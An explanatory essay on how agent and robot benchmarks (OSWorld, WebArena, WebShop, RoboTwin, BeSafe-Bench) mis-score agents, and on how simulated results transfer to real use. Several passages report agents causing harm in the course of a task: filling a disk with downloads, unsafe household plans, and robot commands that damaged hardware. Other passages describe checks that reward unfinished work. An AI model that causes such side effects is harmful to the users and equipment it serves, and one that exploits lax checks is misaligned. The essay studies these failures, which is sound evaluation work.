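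Skilled human shoppers earned the full score on only 59.6% of requests. Yao and colleagues wrote a program that could see the hidden lists and try every product and option in the search results. Using the shoppers' own final queries, it earned the full score 87.8% of the time, so a fully matching product was usually available and the shoppers missed it or chose the wrong option. The rule may still be too strict, because the experiment didn't measure how many of the shoppers' near misses a real customer would have accepted.

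OSWorld's scripts inspect files, settings and web pages, which can be correct in many ways. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) reports that about ten people spent roughly two months fixing more than 300 issues, although the lab had spent over 400 hours checking the tasks before their release. Probably well under 300 tasks were faulty, since a task can have several issues. One task asked for double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, and the script accepted only one way of treating the empty line between them. The lab had marked a task to change the background of the code editor VS Code as impossible, but agents did it with an extension. Other tasks broke because websites changed their layout or blocked automated visitors.

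Errors remained after the repair. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two AI models reviewed every attempt, and two groups of people reviewed 104, including all those where the models disagreed. Of the 57 failures from OSWorld-Verified, 10 were wrongly recorded, eight because the agent had completed the task and two because the task was broken. One broken task required the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. In WebArena, 5 of 23 recorded failures were wrong because the check rejected acceptable answers. With so few attempts, the true share for WebArena could plausibly be from 10% to 42%.

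Dong and colleagues looked only at failures, but WebArena's checks also pass some wrong answers. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a question about the time needed to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer was 63 minutes. An agent answered 45 plus 8 minutes, or 53, and the language model judge accepted this. Another 176 tasks only require the answer to include certain phrases, according to *Surfer 2* (2025), so a wrong answer can pass if it contains them.

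*Surfer 2* corrected the labels of 71 WebArena tasks before testing its own agent. This may have made its score more accurate, but it also made the score harder to compare with others. XLANG Lab complains that some developers likewise changed OSWorld tasks to get higher scores. Developers can avoid this problem by using the same corrected benchmark. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) uses one called WebArena-Verified, which has audited reference answers and checks that always give the same verdict on the same result. Developers can also publish both the original and corrected scores, as *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) does after people have reviewed every recorded failure.

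Before release, *OSWORLD 2.0* used manual review, tests written by coding agents and trial runs by leading models to find ways of earning credit without doing the work. For example, a driving route could pass a task that asks for the shortest walking route if the script checks only the points along the way. *OSWORLD 2.0* also looked for correct solutions that lost points over harmless differences in format. Where it could define the range of acceptable results, it made the check more tolerant. Otherwise it made the instruction more precise or dropped the task.

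### Errors in simulated rooms

Checks in simulators have the same weaknesses. BEHAVIOR's bacon-cooking task requires every slice to be cooked, but *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* points out that burned bacon still counts as cooked and that the task doesn't require the agent to turn off the stove.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, searched for such errors in RoboDojo and two other robot benchmarks, RoboTwin 2.0 and RoboCasa365. A language model read each task's instruction and checking code and proposed situations in which the two might conflict. It then built those situations in the simulator and ran the original check. A second model, which never saw the code, judged from pictures of the scene whether the robot had done the task. This process found 61 defects in 49 of the 142 tasks examined. Forty defects gave credit for unfinished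 work, and 21 rejected work that satisfied the instruction. Two people independently confirmed every defect.

Many RoboTwin errors arose because the code read the command sent to the gripper instead of the position of its fingers. A robot holding a computer mouse 21 cm above a stand passed as soon as it received the command to let go. In the "click bell" task, the success rate of the robot model X-VLA fell from 95% to 20% once the check required the gripper to touch the bell. RoboDojo's checks were mostly too strict. One rejected a digit 8 placed upside down, although it looks the same either way up.

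Song and colleagues repaired the checks and applied the old and new versions to the same attempts.

| Robot model and benchmark | Original score | Repaired score | Successes that were wrong | Failures that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA, RoboTwin 2.0 | 93.1% | 90.0% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| π₀.₅, RoboTwin 2.0 | 46.2% | 42.3% | 10.2% | 1.6% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1, RoboCasa365 | 38.2% | 34.8% | 12.5% | 2.2% |
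| VPP, RoboDojo | 30.0% | 39.1% | 0.0% | 13.0% |

The columns are related by a simple formula. If s is the original score, a the share of successes that are wrong and b the share of failures that are wrong, then

corrected score = s × (1 − a) + (1 − s) × b

For π₀.₅ this gives 0.462 × 0.898 + 0.538 × 0.016 ≈ 0.423. The formula also shows why an audit of failures alone can mislead. If 22% of WebArena's failures are recorded wrongly, correcting them would raise an agent's score of 60% by 0.40 × 0.22, or about 9 points. If 15% of the agent's successes were also recorded wrongly, correcting those would lower the score by 0.60 × 0.15, or 9 points, and roughly cancel the gain.

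VPP's gain probably overstates the effect on RoboDojo as a whole. The percentages are consistent with ten attempts on each of the 11 tasks with defects. If only those tasks were tested, the change across all 42 tasks would be about a quarter as large, or a little over 2 points. That is still close to GPT-6 Astra's 3-point lead over DM0.5 on the same benchmark.

### Whether the interface does the work or blocks it

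A program with no understanding of language can get a respectable average score in WebShop. Yao and colleagues wrote one that pastes the whole request into the search box and buys the first result without choosing any options. It averaged 45.6 points out of 100, compared with 62.4 for their best-scoring trained agent, mainly because the shop's search engine found products similar to the request. But only 9.6% of its purchases met the request in full, compared with about 29% for the trained agents, so the percentage of purchases that fully meet the request is better evidence of shopping ability than the average score.

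An agent can score well on a task without using the skill the task seems to test. GPT-4o did as well in EB-ALFRED's simulated kitchens without images as with them, so its score is little evidence that it could find its way around a kitchen by sight. Similarly, an agent that edits files with scripts may pass a desktop task without showing that it can use the desktop programs.

The harness can change a score greatly even when the model and tasks stay the same. In *RealGUINoise*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran several ready-made harnesses on the same web tasks and counted a task as completed if at least one of three attempts succeeded. With GPT-5.5 as the model, Self-Operating Computer completed 85.6% of the tasks and WebVoyager completed 31.3%. Someone who saw only the WebVoyager result might conclude that GPT-5.5 couldn't do most of these tasks.

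When an agent completes a task and the check is right, that combination of model and harness can do the task at least sometimes. Failure is weaker evidence about the model, because the same model might have succeeded with another harness. For example, on a two-armed robot with many-jointed hands, GPT-6 Astra failed all three attempts to grasp an object when it had to work out the finger movements itself. With grasping scripts written by a person, it succeeded three times out of three.

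Sometimes the environment blocks the agent altogether. Dong and colleagues found that 5 of 23 failures in AssistantBench, which uses the live web, resulted from dead search engines or tests designed to keep out automated visitors. They counted these as broken tasks, which is right for measuring the model's skill, but a customer who wants an agent to find a restaurant on the web today would still count them as failures.

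### Whether the tasks and conditions resemble real use

A small group of trained annotators wrote about 90% of OSWorld 2.0's tasks. They learned each field from tutorials, official documentation and the software itself, and drew on online discussions and their own work. Interviews with practitioners produced good tasks but cost too much to use widely. The benchmark's tasks are much closer to real work than a two-minute exercise, but practitioners such as accountants might have chosen different ones.

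People also can't easily predict from their own experience which other tasks an agent could do. Among OSWorld 2.0 tasks that take a skilled person less than 30 minutes, 44.4% were hard for agents and only 11.1% were easy. A task counted as hard if the five models in the analysis averaged less than 0.3 in partial credit. Moving pop-ups, for example, hardly slow people down but can be difficult for agents to handle.

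Real screens are also messier than most test environments. Wu and colleagues added 42 kinds of disturbance to 172 web tasks and 35 phone tasks, without changing what the user wanted or what counted as success. All seven agent programs completed fewer tasks. The table gives the relative fall for each category, so a drop from 40% to 20% appears as 50%.

| Disturbance | Example | Relative fall in completed tasks |
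|---|---|---|
| Visual | Larger text, or an advertisement over part of the screen | 16.0% |
| Behavioural | A control that doesn't respond as expected | 23.1% |
| Logical | Misleading or contradictory labels | 26.7% |
| Temporal | An incoming call, or a page that loads late | 35.3% |

The phone agent AppAgent had the largest fall of any single agent, 78.6%, from 14 completed tasks out of 35 to 3. The phone figures are rough because these counts are small. GPT-5.5 judged all the runs, and in a pilot study it agreed with people on 94% of its verdicts about whether a task was completed.

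Counting the best of three attempts also makes the agents look more dependable than they are. If every task were equally difficult and an agent had probability p of completing it in one attempt, it would succeed at least once in three attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)³. Self-Operating Computer's 85.6% on undisturbed pages would then imply a single-attempt rate of 48%, and its 71.4% with disturbances would imply 34%. The real single-attempt rates are probably higher because tasks vary in difficulty, but they can't exceed 85.6% and 71.4%. The single-attempt rate is more relevant to a user who asks an agent to do something once.

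Researchers have also tested robots in altered conditions. Song and colleagues mention LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus, which change the objects, layouts and instructions of existing simulated tasks. Such tests can expose models that have memorised the arrangements in their training data. ManipScope similarly exposed models that moved the same block regardless of the instruction. Zhang and colleagues altered what GPT-6 Astra saw and how its robot moved in a simulated task of picking up a named object, using eight layouts that Astra had already solved.

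| Change | Successes out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Camera images upside down | 8 |
| Camera images mirrored left to right | 6 |
| No view from the head camera | 6 |
| Only the right wrist camera | 3 |
| Each movement off target by about 10 cm on average | 3 |
| Direction of the coordinate axes reversed | 4 |

Turning the images upside down did not visibly hurt Astra's performance, but removing most of the camera views hurt it a lot. Some of the losses may be due to chance, because Astra attempted each layout only once per condition and might not have solved all eight again even without changes. The successes are still informative. In one run with reversed axes, Astra detected and corrected its error about which directions were forward and backward.

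Most embodied benchmarks also state goals more precisely than people do. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* introduces a simulated apartment in which the agent receives only a request, such as making breakfast before the resident leaves. Time passes while the model thinks. Astra opened the refrigerator with one hand, but the open door kept its other hand from reaching the bacon. In another run, it watched an egg cook and correctly decided to turn off the burner, but did so about 90 seconds after the egg had set, when the egg had already charred. These are a few selected failures, so they show only that such mistakes happen.

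### Whether results carry over to real websites and robots

In 2022, Yao and colleagues tested agents trained in WebShop on amazon.com and ebay.com. They used 100 of WebShop's shopping requests and scored the results by hand. The table gives the share of requests that each shopper met in full.

| Shopper | WebShop | amazon.com | ebay.com |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that buys the first result | 9.6% | 19% | 7% |
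| Agent that learned from human shoppers | 29.1% | 27% | 21% |
| Same agent after further practice with rewards | 28.7% | 25% | 21% |
| People | 50% on average, 59.6% for experts | 65% | 40% |

The agents did about as well on Amazon as in WebShop, the simulated shop. Their success rates dropped slightly on Amazon, but this could be chance, since the standard error of a 25% success rate over 100 requests is about 4 points. The simple program did twice as well on Amazon, probably because Amazon has a better search engine, and the further-trained agent's lead over it shrank from 19 points in WebShop to 6 on Amazon.

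WebShop was a favourable case because its products came from Amazon. OSWorld has another advantage because its agents already use real programs. An agent working in OSWorld's copy of LibreOffice edits a real spreadsheet, and much the same steps should work on an ordinary computer.

A simulated robot arm's score doesn't directly show how a real arm would perform, so researchers compare simulated and physical results for the same models. According to *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, such studies have shown that simulation can predict real results for short tabletop tasks, including a few with soft objects, but not for long household activities. Even a simulator that predicts which models are better may not predict how often they succeed. If three models scored 80%, 60% and 40% in simulation and 40%, 30% and 20% on a real robot, the correlation would be perfect, but each model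 would succeed only half as often on the robot as in simulation.

The same research team ran GPT-6 Astra on eight real robots, from single arms to a humanoid, with a person holding an emergency stop.

| Task | Successes |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
| Folding cloth, on one of the robot arms | 2 of 4 |
| Navigating and searching, on one mobile robot | 9 of 23 |
| Inserting a plug, on three robots | 0 of 11 |

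As in simulation, Astra did worst on precise work. Its eleven failures to insert a plug don't rule out occasional success, because even with a 24% success rate it would fail all eleven attempts about one time in 20.

Astra's 81.9% on RoboDojo depended on a step limit raised tenfold, an advantage that mostly disappeared on real hardware. Contact with a table could trigger a protective stop that ended the attempt. One robot's finger joints reached 62 °C during repeated grasps, and another robot's torso overheated, ending both of its attempts to collect flowers. The humanoid spent about 90% of each run waiting for Astra's next action, and a single handling task took over an hour.

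Zhang and colleagues halted their real-robot trials because Astra repeatedly gave unsafe or physically unreasonable commands, some of which damaged the hardware. Nobody was hurt. It seemed to them that Astra understood the tasks better than it could carry them out safely, but there is no overall success rate because the trials were incomplete. The other team gave Astra written instructions about joint limits and safety, which may have helped it avoid problems this serious, but the robots and tasks also differed.

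### Successes that do harm

An agent can complete a task and cause damage along the way. In *BeSafe-Bench*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens on websites, in phone apps and with simulated robots. They had GPT-5 adapt existing tasks, including some from WebArena, so that carrying them out could cause harm, such as leaking private data or creating a physical hazard. The users in these tasks have no bad intentions. Programs and a GPT-5 judge then checked whether the agent completed the task and whether it caused the harm.

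| Setting | Agent | Completed safely | Completed unsafely | Unsafe share of completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | GPT-5 | 9.6% | 14.9% | 61% |
| Phone apps | GPT-5 | 17.3% | 6.7% | 28% |
| Household planning with named skills | GPT-5 | 24.8% | 41.0% | 62% |
| Robot arm control | OpenVLA-OFT | 35.2% | 21.7% | 38% |

OpenVLA-OFT completed 35.2% of its tasks safely, the highest rate among the 13 agents. GPT-5 completed far more household tasks than web tasks, but about three fifths of its successes in both settings were unsafe. In another 60% of the web tasks, it failed and also did something unsafe. A completion rate can therefore be a very poor measure of safety. The models are old by late 2026, and every task had a built-in risk, so the figures don't estimate how often current agents cause harm in everyday use.

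A safety rate can also mislead on its own. In the phone tasks, an older GPT-4 model had the highest rate, 79.2%, mostly because it failed before reaching anything dangerous. The rate also depends on when safety is checked. In household planning, a small Qwen model met 74% of the safety conditions that applied at the end of a task but only 9% of those that applied during it.

In the simulated apartment, Astra left a refrigerator open for almost eight minutes while it carried fruit to the table. The door was closed when the episode ended, so a check of the final state would have missed the problem. Some OSWorld 2.0 tasks include separate checks for harmful side effects. In one task, an agent noticed that the computer had about 398 megabytes of free disk space, then downloaded 372 megabytes of audio and filled the disk.

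Disturbances make unsafe behaviour more likely, even in agents with an almost perfect safety record on clean screens. In *RealGUINoise*, the share of runs without an unsafe action fell from 98.6% on clean screens to 78.6% with disturbances for Claude's computer-use agent, and from 100% to 54.3% for AppAgent.

### What defenders of each kind of benchmark can say

Defenders of desktop benchmarks can argue that errors in the checks are too small to change the main finding. If 17.5% of Claude Opus 4.8's failures on OSWorld-Verified had been marked wrongly, its score would rise only from 83.5% to about 86%. The best score on OSWorld in 2024 was 12%. XLANG Lab also offers to run other developers' agents on its own platform, so that all agents face the same version of the tasks. These are good arguments for OSWorld as a test of short, clearly defined jobs in real software, but weaker support for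 the claim that an agent could do an office worker's job, which includes longer tasks, interruptions and care not to damage anything. Claude Opus 4.8 completed only about a fifth of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0.

The best evidence in defence of robot simulators comes from the audit that found 61 defects. After Song and colleagues repaired the checks, the models' rankings stayed the same on all three benchmarks. The gaps between models changed, and in RoboDojo, VPP nearly caught up with the leader. A simulator can therefore be a reasonable guide to which robot model is better even when its percentages are inaccurate.

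Simulators also make large tests possible. Zhang and colleagues ran Astra 2,100 times on RoboDojo, which gives its 22.48% success rate a standard error of about 0.9 points. With 18 attempts, about as many as in the largest groups of real-robot trials, the standard error would be about 10 points. Running dozens of robot models on the same physical hardware would be impractical, and the damage in the team's real-robot trials is a good reason to test models in simulation first.

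Simulated failures may be more informative than simulated successes. Simulators typically leave out real-world time pressure, overheating and worn parts, so a robot that can't insert a tube in simulation will probably struggle to insert a real one. But some failures come from the simulator itself, which can make a good grasp slip if it models contact badly.
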